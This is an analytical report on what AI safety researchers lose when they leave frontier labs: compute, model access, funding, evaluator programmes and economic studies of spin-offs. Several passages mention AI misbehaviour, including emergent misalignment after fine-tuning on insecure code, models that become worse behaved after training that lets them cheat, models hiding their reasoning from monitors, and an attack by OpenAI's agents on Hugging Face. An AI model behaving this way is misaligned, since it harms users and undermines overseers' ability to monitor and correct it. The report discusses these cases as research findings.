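In an open letter, the three said they had kept to "the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups, and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Anthropic gave its staff a clearer rule that October, when it let METR employees work inside the company. Staff should share information with the METR employees, except in listed categories such as model architectures. Under a rule like that, outsiders could more easily judge the case against Balesni and Korbak.

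OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include bringing outside safety auditors into the company and keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats asked Altman to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them.

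On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations, including METR, would assess its safety work from within. Altman had promised in September that such assessors would have "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and Korbak called the earlier promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop. Zvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of the four, may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

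Late in November, coverage still described the three only as former OpenAI researchers. Greenblatt has joined METR.

### A half-finished method

Suppose a researcher at a San Francisco lab resigns to join a nonprofit. For eight months she has looked for a way to stop a strong model from copying its weak supervisor's mistakes. She started from OpenAI's published weak-to-strong paper, tried 40 changes to the training objective, and found one that worked on her lab's newest model. The lab has not published her work.

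| What she had | May she use it at the nonprofit? | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The weak-to-strong paper and its code | Yes | No replacement needed |
| Her judgement about experiments | Yes | No replacement needed |
| Her own training code | No | New code, written from the published method |
| The lab's strong model | No | An open-weight model, which may behave differently |
| The lab's human preference data | No | Public data sets or newly paid raters |
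| The change that worked | Only with the lab's permission | An independent discovery |
| The 39 changes that failed | Only with the lab's permission | Running the experiments again |

She can therefore rebuild the starting point in a few weeks. The eight months of results are much harder to recover, although she remembers most of them. A new colleague who happened to think of the same 40 ideas and tried them in random order would need about 20 attempts on average to find the one that worked, which is nearly five months at a week per attempt.

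A departing researcher can't give her new colleagues a hint to shorten their search, because the hint would disclose the lab's secret. The nonprofit could give the project to people who have never seen the lab's work and have them keep dated records of the public sources they use. Independent discovery is legal, and the records would help prove that it was independent. But the researcher, who understands the problem best, would have to stay away from it, perhaps until someone else publishes the answer.

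A lab might never sue a small nonprofit over a safety method, but lawyers would still advise caution. The nonprofit may have reason to follow that advice, since it may want access to the lab's models.

### Publishing before leaving

If the lab had let her publish the method before she resigned, she would have avoided most of these difficulties. Information in a published paper is no longer secret, so the author can use it in her next job, and others can continue the work if she doesn't. Researchers who have resigned have little influence over what the lab publishes, so a habit of publishing early helps more than a request in the final week.

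The Superalignment team published its weak-to-strong paper and code five months before OpenAI dissolved the team, so Leike could say openly that his new job at Anthropic would include the subject. Balesni and Korbak can also keep working on the argument of their 2025 paper anywhere, because the paper is public and has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They have to leave behind whatever they learned at OpenAI about the design of its unreleased models.

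Labs decide what their staff may publish, and they have become more cautious. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was imposing a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Miles Brundage gave limits on publication as one reason for leaving OpenAI. A refusal can be justified when publishing a safety method would also help competitors build more capable models, as may be the case at Safe Superintelligence, or when a result is unfinished and may turn out to be wrong.

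Even published papers usually omit failed attempts. In the example above, a list of the 39 failures would save a successor months of work, but a lab gains little by publishing such a list.

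## How much compute and model access does an agenda lose outside a lab?

How much compute and model access a researcher loses by leaving a lab depends on her subject. Some safety research takes little more than time and colleagues, while some requires observing a lab's newest model during training. A researcher who has to repeat failed experiments at a nonprofit needs compute and a model capable enough to show the same effects.

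### What each kind of research needs

This table runs from the least demanding work to the most.

| Kind of research | What it needs | What an outside group cannot get |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Time, colleagues and paid use of AI models | Almost nothing is missing |
| Evaluation through an interface | Permission to question a model and read its answers | Unreleased models, hidden reasoning, versions without safeguards |
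| Interpretability | A model's parameters | The internals of closed models |
| Fine-tuning | The parameters, or a lab's paid fine-tuning service | Full control over how a closed model is retrained |
| Studies of frontier training runs | Training data, reward signals and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | All of it, unless a lab invites the group in |

An outside group can evaluate, study the internals of, and retrain any model it can rent or download. It has limited or no access to the newest closed models, and none to frontier training runs.

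Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, shows how much outsiders can do without a lab's internal access. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, most of them outside the large labs, paid for OpenAI's fine-tuning service and trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code that had no comments pointing out the flaws. The model then praised dictators and gave malicious advice in about a fifth of its answers to a set of unrelated questions. Explaining this behavior required access to the model's internals. OpenAI's own researchers had that access, and a few months later they found features resembling a villainous character, which the training had made more active. Other researchers reproduced the effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, whose internals anyone can inspect.

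Anthropic trained a model in environments where it could cheat, and the model became worse behaved in other ways too. Geoffrey Irving said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that UK AISI had done something similar with open-weight models. Outsiders could therefore run this kind of experiment, but they would need a company's records to tell whether training had caused the same damage in one of its commercial models.

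### The money on each side

Anthropic's stock-market filing has the best recent figures on a frontier lab's compute. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion of this and free users for at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, which the filing does not break down further. Total spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

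In the best breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on training and research in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Most of the $5 billion went on experiments, and only a small share went on the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI explains that a frontier company has many plausible directions to explore and has to run experiments to find out which ones work. A safety researcher who leaves loses access to these experiments as well as to the finished model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

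The largest sums outside the labs come from Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety nonprofits. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies weaknesses and deception in AI models, has several backers, listed in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

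| Recipient | Amount | Period or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108 million firm, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and compute needs | No period given |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years from 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million, committed in 2025 | Growth from 15 to more than 30 researchers |
| Alignment Project | £15 million in July 2025, over £27 million by early 2026 | Grants to outside researchers worldwide |

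UK AISI created the Alignment Project for people in universities and small groups. At its launch, Amazon Web Services contributed £5 million in cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*. OpenAI later added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If those 60 shared the fund's entire £27 million, they would average £450,000 each, enough for a few researchers and modest experiments.

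Anthropic's $5.93 billion averages about $33 million a day. At that rate, Resolution's full grant would last five days, the Alignment Project's fund about one day, and everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 about a month.

That comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of leaving, because most of a lab's research compute is not used for safety. The labs do not publish the share that is. OpenAI reportedly gave its Superalignment team 1–2% of its compute after promising 20%. If Anthropic spent 1–2% of the $5.93 billion on safety research, that would be $59 million to $119 million in six months. At that low level of funding, the whole Resolution grant would cover about eight to sixteen months of compute.

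Resolution also has better control over the compute it buys, because as a nonprofit it has no customers competing for it. Anthropic shares one pool of compute across all its work and says customer demand exceeds its supply, so safety experiments there compete with sales.

An organization outside a lab pays more for the same use of a model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion serving them, so on average they paid nearly seven dollars for each dollar of running costs. Anthropic's own researchers can use Claude at cost, although each hour they use may displace a paying customer. The difference matters most for Resolution's plan to automate research, which depends on buying huge numbers of tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies charge for. The labs are also automating research quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*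 reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

### What Resolution can afford

Neither Resolution nor Coefficient Giving gave a duration when they announced the grant. Coefficient Giving's other large awards that year cover two years for Redwood and three for Epoch AI, so either length is plausible for Resolution.

Suppose each person costs $500,000 a year, with about $350,000 for pay and the rest for taxes, benefits, offices, travel and security. Resolution says its pay is well above the norm at nonprofits and universities but doesn't include the equity that frontier labs offer. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff.

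| Staff | Years | Cost of staff | Left for compute from $108 million | Left for compute from $160 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | $40 million | $68 million | $120 million |
| 40 | 3 | $60 million | $48 million | $100 million |
| 80 | 2 | $80 million | $28 million | $80 million |
| 80 | 3 | $120 million | $12 million short | $40 million |

The compute budget could therefore be anything from nothing to $60 million a year. The organization will grow gradually, so staff should cost less at first. If it grew evenly from 30 people to 60 over two years, staff would cost $45 million and leave $63 million of the firm money, minus a small amount that Resolution has set aside for grants to others. The compute budget also depends heavily on pay. At $700,000 a person per year, 80 people would cost $112 million over two years and leave none of the firm money for compute.

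If Resolution employed 40 staff for two years on the firm money, it would have $34 million a year for compute. Epoch AI put the usual rental price of an H100, Nvidia's standard AI processor in 2024, at about $2 an hour. At that price, $34 million would rent around 1,900 H100s running continuously for a year, if Resolution spent nothing on tokens. OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, nearly 900 times as many.

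These sums are why the founders rule out large training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even at the low end of both ranges and $1.50 per H100-hour, the run would have cost about $130 million, more than the firm part of Resolution's grant. Labs have since built much larger models.

Resolution planned from the start to raise $100–150 million first and at least ten times as much later, if it could show that its automated research worked. A second round of that size would equal four to seven weeks of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in early 2026. Irving expects diminishing returns to spending on tokens or processors within one research area. If he is right, an organization with a fraction of a lab's budget could get a much larger fraction of its results, at least for work that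 does not need a frontier training run.

### Substitutes for a lab's models and machines

Open-weight models are the most dependable substitute, because nobody can take back a copy that researchers have already downloaded. Researchers can also read the model's internals, retrain it and remove its safeguards. However, developers can stop publishing new ones. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI placed it six to seven months behind the closed models. The gap may be different for other abilities.

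A six-month lag does little harm to someone who studies how neural networks learn, but it is a serious handicap for someone looking for dangerous abilities, since companies and their customers would have the dangerous model for months before an outsider could examine its equivalent. Developers also usually keep training data and checkpoints private. One exception is Pythia, a family of 16 models from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which published 154 checkpoints for each so that others could follow the training. The largest has only 12 billion parameters. Irving has a similar experiment in mind, in which he would save perhaps a thousand checkpoints of a small model and use them to map the points at which training can turn towards good or bad behaviour. But such findings may not hold for a commercial model. A method that Anthropic's agents developed in an $18,000 experiment failed on Claude Sonnet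 4.

Governments can provide compute. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia processors roughly comparable to the H100, nearly three times as many as Resolution could rent in the case above, but researchers across the country share them. In the United States, a pilot programme for a National AI Research Resource has offered time on federal and donated machines since 2024. The US government has also paid for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers read and alter their internals remotely, even if they could not run the models themselves. Public compute is allocated for a fixed period, and officials can change their priorities at the next allocation. It does not include access to closed models, so outside groups still face the lag.

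Most lab access programmes offer credits for the same interface that customers use. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has let researchers apply for up to $1,000 of credits, enough for a small evaluation. Government institutes have negotiated much better terms, including access to models before release, and Irving's team gave up that advantage when it left UK AISI. All of these arrangements are voluntary, so a lab can refuse access, delay it or attach conditions. A lab can also retire a model that an outside group has studied, after which nobody outside the lab can repeat the experiment.

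Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab for an outside organization, come closest to recovering what a departing researcher loses. They may see unreleased models and talk to the people who trained them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the filing commits Anthropic to hosting such evaluators whatever its rivals do. However, labs admit evaluators to assess the labs' safety rather than to pursue a safety agenda. An evaluator from METR might discover that a model hides its reasoning but could not order a month of training runs to test a fix. OpenAI already limits what its evaluators may read and publish, and any lab can end the arrangement.

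### Security and size

Resolution's founders want a large organization partly to spread the cost of the security that labs may demand. They expect this to matter more as labs keep some of their newest models from the public for long periods. A lab may be unable to share a model at all if others also decide who gets access.

If a lab's requirements cost $5 million a year to meet regardless of group size, an organization of 80 people would pay about $62,500 per person. A group of ten would pay $500,000 per person, which would double its costs under the salary assumption above. This is a good argument for a large organization when the research needs the newest closed models.

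The argument for an organization building its own secure site is weaker when applied generally, because several small groups could share one or a government could run it for them. Resolution says it does not know how sharing its tools with smaller organizations would fit with the security that labs demand. Security can also conflict with the founders' wish to publish quickly and openly. Labs also have no obligation to share a model, however much an organization spends.

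Much of the argument for research that needs less compute comes from Irving. He says everyone who studies the alignment of superintelligence has to find a stand-in for an AI that does not exist yet. The labs use their newest models. It takes less compute to run a small experiment on a problem that a superintelligent AI is expected to cause. His example is the game of Go, in which a program that trains for long enough against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. An AI whose human supervisor is too weak to notice its mistakes could fail in the same way. Theory takes even less compute, because it replaces the future AI with a mathematical model.

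The labs' newest models are also imperfect stand-ins for superintelligent AIs. When two of today's AIs debate, Irving said, their accuracy collapses after a few exchanges, while people can keep a debate going for hours. However much access researchers have to a frontier model, they therefore can't yet use it to learn how a long debate between superintelligent AIs would go. He thinks the labs neglect theory largely because experiments have worked so well for them that their staff find it hard to do anything else. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI claims that labs have an advantage in work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but accepts that they have none in many other useful kinds of research.

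How much outsiders lose depends heavily on whether AI changes abruptly when it surpasses people. Irving expects it will. At DeepMind in about 2022, he helped train a chatbot that was fairly good at avoiding racism when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. If good behaviour carries over this badly to new situations, a lab learns little about superintelligence from being half a year ahead. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models ought to generalize better. If Reed is right, the newest model is the best available evidence about the next one, and people outside the labs will always have worse evidence. Irving granted that models may come to generalize better but thought it reckless to rely on that. He also agreed with Reed that some of Resolution's planned experiments, on how training shapes a model's personality,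 might be easier in a lab.

### Funding from labs and their shareholders

Some of the money for research outside the labs originally comes from the labs. The Alignment Project lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS among its backers, and OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund. Amazon, which gave the cloud credits, invests in Anthropic, sells it compute, resells Claude and competes with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

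OpenAI says that its money has no influence on which projects the fund chooses. This is believable because expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and UK AISI runs the programme. A lab that funded individual researchers directly would have far more power over them. But a corporate donor can still favour some kinds of research by choosing which funds to support.

Funding from AI companies' shareholders is harder to avoid. FAR.AI names five main supporters and argues that a varied base of funders helps it stay independent, but four of the five have ties to the AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, supports the AI Safety Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, Schmidt Sciences belongs to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Coefficient Giving's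 largest donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn, Schmidt and Moskovitz among the investors. They may have sold or given away their shares since.

A research director who knows that such donors fund the work may drop a critical paragraph without being asked. Some evidence suggests that this has not silenced people. Coefficient Giving presents Redwood as one of its successes partly because Ryan Greenblatt helped to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But that investigation embarrassed a competitor of Anthropic, so it is a poor test of whether Anthropic's investors tolerate criticism of Anthropic. Irving's interview is a better test. He said that AI companies should slow down now, and he called it convenient that the heads of the labs will consider only a slowdown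 that they all join. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as taking the same position as the lab heads.

The issue will become more pressing if, as the founders of Resolution expect, much of the next funding comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, and from people made rich by Anthropic's stock-market listing. Safety nonprofits' income would then rise and fall with the value of the companies they study, and a finding that led a government to block a major product could reduce their own funding. Donors could limit the problem by selling their shares before they give, or by committing money several years in advance.

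Resolution's current grant is fairly well protected from being cut over the researchers' findings, because the $52 million that is still uncertain depends on hiring and compute needs and has no stated link to results. Renewal will be harder to protect, since Resolution has only one funder to ask for now.

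## What do studies of spin-offs and of people who change employer predict?

Economists have long studied people who leave an employer and continue the same work elsewhere. The industries and professions they studied have had far more departures than AI safety, so their results can suggest what usually happens when researchers move.

### Spin-offs after disagreements

Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, studied companies founded by employees of an established firm in the same industry. In many innovative industries, these spin-offs make up at least a fifth of new companies, and they tend to do better than other start-ups. In the histories of leading spin-offs in cars, semiconductors and lasers, Klepper and Thompson found a pattern of senior people leaving after they lost a disagreement about technology or management. Earlier theories had instead attributed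 spin-offs to employees hiding discoveries from their employer, firms turning down ideas that would compete with their own products, or employees learning the business and then copying it.

The laser company Spectra-Physics considered making its helium-neon laser smaller but decided against it. A manager who had worked on the idea left and helped found Uniphase, whose work led to hand-held scanners. Xerox abandoned helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, and some of its technical staff founded Omnichrome to continue making them.

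The Xerox case is the closest parallel to a lab dropping a safety agenda. *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) models a firm considering whether to replace an old technology with a new one of unknown value. Some managers leave because the firm refuses to switch, and others leave because it does switch and they would rather pay to continue with the old technology. Leike's move to Anthropic resembles the second kind of departure. But Omnichrome, the Xerox spin-off, could sell its lasers, whereas a safety agenda rarely has customers and needs a donor or another lab to pay for it.

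Klepper and Thompson also built a model to predict who leaves and when. A team of managers looks for the best strategy, which none of them knows. They start with the same view, and each then receives evidence and shares it with the others. As Klepper and Thompson (2005), in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, had noted, rational people who talk to each other should end up agreeing. The later model avoids this by assuming that one manager has better evidence than the others and knows it, while her colleagues give everyone's evidence equal weight. The firm follows an average of the managers' views, weighted by their influence. The better-informed manager leaves when

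$$(\theta_n - x)^2 \ge k$$

where $\theta_n$ is the strategy she thinks best, $x$ is the firm's strategy and $k$ is the cost of starting a new firm.

Suppose the managers of a lab are deciding what percentage of its compute to spend on long-term safety research. One manager, who has a quarter of the influence, thinks 20% is best. The others think 4% is best, so the lab settles on 8%. The gap between her figure and the lab's is 12 points, or 144 when squared, so she stays if $k$ is 150. A reorganization then halves her influence, and the lab's figure falls to 6%. The gap is now 14 points, or 196 when squared, so she leaves, although nobody has changed their mind about safety.

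Spin-offs are more common after a takeover or the arrival of an outside chief executive because both tend to reduce existing managers' influence. Leike's case fits this pattern, as he resigned six months after the Superalignment team lost Sutskever's influence.

The model also predicts that a firm's rate of spin-offs rises as the firm ages, then falls. Managers need time to develop different views, but eventually they have enough evidence that their views all end up close to the right answer. Among car, laser, semiconductor and law firms, the rate of spin-offs rose until a firm was about 14 years old and then fell. OpenAI was five when Anthropic's founders left and eight when it dissolved the Superalignment team, and Anthropic is younger than OpenAI. If AI labs follow this pattern, the rate at which people leave both companies to start new ones will rise for several more years.

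Other predictions fit AI less well. Good firms produce more and better spin-offs than weak ones, but according to the model, they do so when performing worse than similar firms. Fairchild Semiconductor, which produced 24 spin-offs, including Intel, was in decline when most of the founders of those companies left, but OpenAI lost safety researchers while its business was growing quickly.

Klepper and Thompson admit that spin-offs succeed in their model almost by assumption, because they assume that the person who leaves is better informed. The model therefore gives no reason to think that a safety researcher who lost an argument was right. It also assumes that all the managers want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it, so more evidence brings them closer to agreement. Dario Amodei and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because they no longer trusted its leaders, and no experiment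 could have settled that. The model also covers only people who start firms. Leike could join an existing company that already wanted his research, which made leaving much easier for him.

### Star analysts who changed banks

*Can They Take it With Them?* (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) followed analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. These analysts research companies and advise the bank's clients on those companies' shares. The study defined stars as the analysts whom clients ranked highest in an annual poll by the magazine Institutional Investor. Stars who changed employer did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. Their performance fell by about 20% on average, according to a Harvard Business Review article by Groysberg and his co-authors on the same research.

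The published version of *Can They Take It With Them?* found that how far the analysts' performance fell depended on where they went and who went with them. The last column gives the closest AI safety cases.

| Move | Effect on performance | Similar move in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| To a firm with lesser capabilities | One of the largest falls | Christiano from OpenAI to ARC |
| Without colleagues | One of the largest falls | Schulman from OpenAI to Anthropic |
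| To a firm with equal capabilities | A fall for two years | Schulman from OpenAI to Anthropic |
| To a firm with better capabilities | No significant fall | No clear case |
| With members of the team | No significant fall | Anthropic's founders, and Irving's move to Resolution |

In *Chasing Stars*, a study of more than a thousand star analysts that drew on over 200 interviews, Groysberg attributes much of the analysts' success at their old firms to those firms' resources, culture, networks and colleagues. On that view, a researcher who moves alone from a lab to a small nonprofit should expect the worst results, and one who brings a team should expect much better ones.

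The new employer's reason for hiring also matters. According to *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, stars hired to strengthen something a firm already did had only a short-term decline in performance. Those hired to start something new also did worse in the long term, though bringing colleagues could reduce the decline. Leike had the advantages of both an existing programme and old colleagues at Anthropic. His group's automated researcher appeared nearly two years after his move, but a similar project might have taken as long at OpenAI.

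The comparison with analysts is weak in two ways. Analysts are ranked by polls of clients, which partly measure a bank's reputation and sales force, and a safety researcher doesn't need either. Analysts also publish constantly and are ranked every year, whereas a safety team may have one important result in three years, so even a 20% fall in its output would be hard to detect.

### Surgeons who work in several hospitals

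People who change jobs may differ from those who stay, which is another problem with the evidence on analysts. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) avoided it by studying heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital in the same year. Each surgeon led anaesthetists, nurses and technicians who worked for only one hospital, so the researchers could compare the same surgeon's results with different teams and equipment.

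Surgeons' results at a hospital improved as they operated there more often, but operating more at other hospitals did not significantly help. Huckman and Pisano (quoted in Healthcare Economist, 2009) had preliminary evidence that the reason was familiarity with the hospital's assets.

A later study, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, covers 71 surgeons and more than 6,500 operations in the ten years after a new procedure was introduced. Experience with that procedure improved results more than experience with related ones, but it was also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon gained it. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Yiqun Chen, 2020) covers two heart procedures and examines how often the doctor performing the procedure had worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience, a typical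 difference between teams, reduced deaths within 30 days by 10–13%.

If research works the same way, the skills a safety researcher has practised most at a lab will suffer most from the move. Someone who knows how a lab's training system behaves may have to learn a different one elsewhere, but her broader judgement about experiments will still be useful. A team that moves together keeps its experience of collaborating but loses the benefit of knowing the lab's tools.

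Practice in one place may matter less to researchers than to surgeons, because surgeons repeat the same operation hundreds of times and soon learn whether the patient survived, while researchers rarely repeat anything so exactly. Researchers can also lose less when they change employer by using open-weight models and public software, which are the same everywhere.

### German science after dismissals and bombing

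*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how losing scientists and losing buildings and equipment affected university research. The Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unacceptable, and Allied bombing later destroyed university facilities. Neither loss depended on how well a department was doing at research, so Waldinger could measure the effect of each. The data cover every scientist in the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments of German and Austrian universities at seven points between 1926 and 1980, along with their publications in leading journals.

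| Loss of 10% of | Immediate fall in output | Long-term effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| Buildings and equipment | 0.05 standard deviations | The fall did not persist |

Losing people at first reduced a department's output four times as much as losing the same share of its facilities, and only the loss of people did lasting damage. Dismissing leading scientists did the most harm, partly because they attracted other good scientists.

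Waldinger's results are encouraging for people who leave a lab, since people are the hardest part of a research programme to replace. But he measured what happened to the departments the dismissed scientists had left, so his results do not show how much those scientists achieved elsewhere.

Bombed buildings are also a poor comparison for lost compute. A university could rebuild a laboratory once and use it for decades, whereas a nonprofit that rents processors has to pay for them every month. A permanent cut in a department's annual budget would be a better comparison, but Waldinger did not study one. Equipment for physics and chemistry was also much cheaper in the 1930s than equipment for many sciences is now. The German results may still be a fair guide for theory, such as Christiano's or Irving's, but they probably understate the loss for research that has to retrain large models.

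### When a field loses its leading scientist

Waldinger studied universities, while Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a subject when a leading scientist dies. They looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They used software that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

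After a star scientist died, the star's coauthors published 20.7% less in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years their extra papers made up for the missing ones. Most of these outsiders had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but used newer ideas from other fields, and most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star. The increase was largest for the most influential work, with about 38% more papers reaching the most cited 1% in biomedicine.

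Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. Few stars could have kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 sat on panels that review government grant applications in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. After a star died, fewer newcomers arrived in subfields where the star's collaborators still had influence over grants. The newcomers did not publish more overall, because they gave up work on other subjects.

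These results suggest that when the leader of a safety agenda leaves a lab without colleagues, those who stay will do less of the work, and people with no connection to the leader may take up the question and change it. Newcomers can do this only if the question is public and they have the means to study it. Life scientists who entered a new subfield had their own laboratories and could apply for grants. Outsiders have entered research on debate in the same way, but they can't take over a project that depends on a lab's unreleased model unless the lab hires them.

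Unlike a researcher who dies, one who moves can keep publishing, recruit her old colleagues and discourage challengers from her new post, so the newcomers may never arrive. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to industrial research or to fields that need expensive equipment. They could test the second case only indirectly, by comparing subfields with many clinical trials, about a tenth of the total, with the others. The effects were similar in size, but the sample was too small to be sure.

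### Judging from the cases that became known

Azoulay and colleagues began with every scientist who met their definition of eminence and had died while still active, regardless of what happened to the field afterwards. The AI safety cases come from news reports and founders' announcements. This difference in selection greatly affects any estimate of how often agendas survive.

Suppose researchers take 100 agendas out of frontier labs, and 20 succeed while 80 fail. An observer who hears about all 20 successes but only eight of the failures would conclude that 71% of the agendas (20 of 28) succeeded, when the true figure is 20%.

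Publicity can also bias the list in the other direction. Journalists write about conflicts, so a researcher who leaves after a public dispute is more likely to appear on the list than one who leaves amicably. Outsiders could follow the Superalignment team's dispute over compute partly because OpenAI had made a public promise. If a lab quietly moves three people from a safety project to a product and nobody resigns, there may be no public record, so the list of departures would omit that research agenda.

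Klepper and Thompson's case histories have the same weakness because they cover leading spin-offs. Their industry-wide statistics are better evidence because they also include companies that failed.

Groysberg, Nanda and Prats (2007) found in *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?* that star analysts were more likely than others to start their own businesses. Spin-offs may therefore succeed partly because their founders were unusually good before they left. Anthropic's founders included the people who had run OpenAI's research, so their success is a poor guide to what a less senior safety researcher could achieve by leaving.

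A better study would list everyone who worked on a lab's safety papers in a given year and find out what each of them was studying five years later, including those who stayed and those who gave up the subject. The twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper would be a small start, because they were listed before anyone knew where they would end up. Twelve people from one team are too few to estimate how often research agendas survive, but the public author lists of all the safety papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2023 would include many more.

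## What do departures change in the lab that is left?

Author lists would also help show what became of the researchers who stayed. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organization that is getting worse by leaving it, which he called exit, or by staying and arguing for change, which he called voice.

Hirschman saw that when dissatisfied people leave an organization, the complaints that could improve it can weaken. The Nigerian state railway kept losing freight to lorries without improving its service, because the customers who cared most about quality and would have complained the loudest were the first to switch, and public money covered the railway's losses. A frontier lab may be in a similar position, because the safety researchers most critical of it can easily find work elsewhere and it loses no revenue when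 they go.

Threatening to leave can also give employees more influence over a lab's decisions. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he returned within days. OpenAI had far too few safety researchers for them to make a threat on that scale.

### How the safety staff lost their voice

Most of Kahn's sources thought the Superalignment team relied on Ilya Sutskever to win its arguments over compute. After Altman's return, Sutskever "seemed to disappear" (Fortune, 2024), so the team lost its advocate well before he resigned. Jan Leike was still there to argue for the team, but OpenAI kept refusing its requests for compute.

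The safety staff also lost allies on the board when three directors who had focused on AGI safety left. Altman had earlier rebuked one of them, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company, according to Fortune (2024). In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. The Information pointed out that its members were Altman and three other directors, half of a board of eight. An employee who objected to one of Altman's decisions would have been appealing to a committee he sat on. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had just joined the board, became its chair.

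Leike ended his resignation thread by telling the remaining staff that they could bring about the cultural change OpenAI needed, and that he was counting on them. Few of them had as much influence as he'd had as co-leader of a team that OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its compute.

### Kokotajlo's count

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 of them remained, a loss of nearly half in a few months. The estimate excludes staff who work on the safety of current models, for example by preventing those models from writing malware.

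Kokotajlo had resigned four months earlier and did not publish a list, so his figure of 14 departures out of 30 is an insider's recollection. Goldman named ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns and John Schulman, which accounts for most of the 14. The total of 30 looks low, since the Superalignment team alone still had about 25 members when Leike resigned. With a broader definition of AGI safety, the share who had left would probably be smaller. The article does not give turnover for the rest of the company, so it cannot show whether safety researchers left unusually often.

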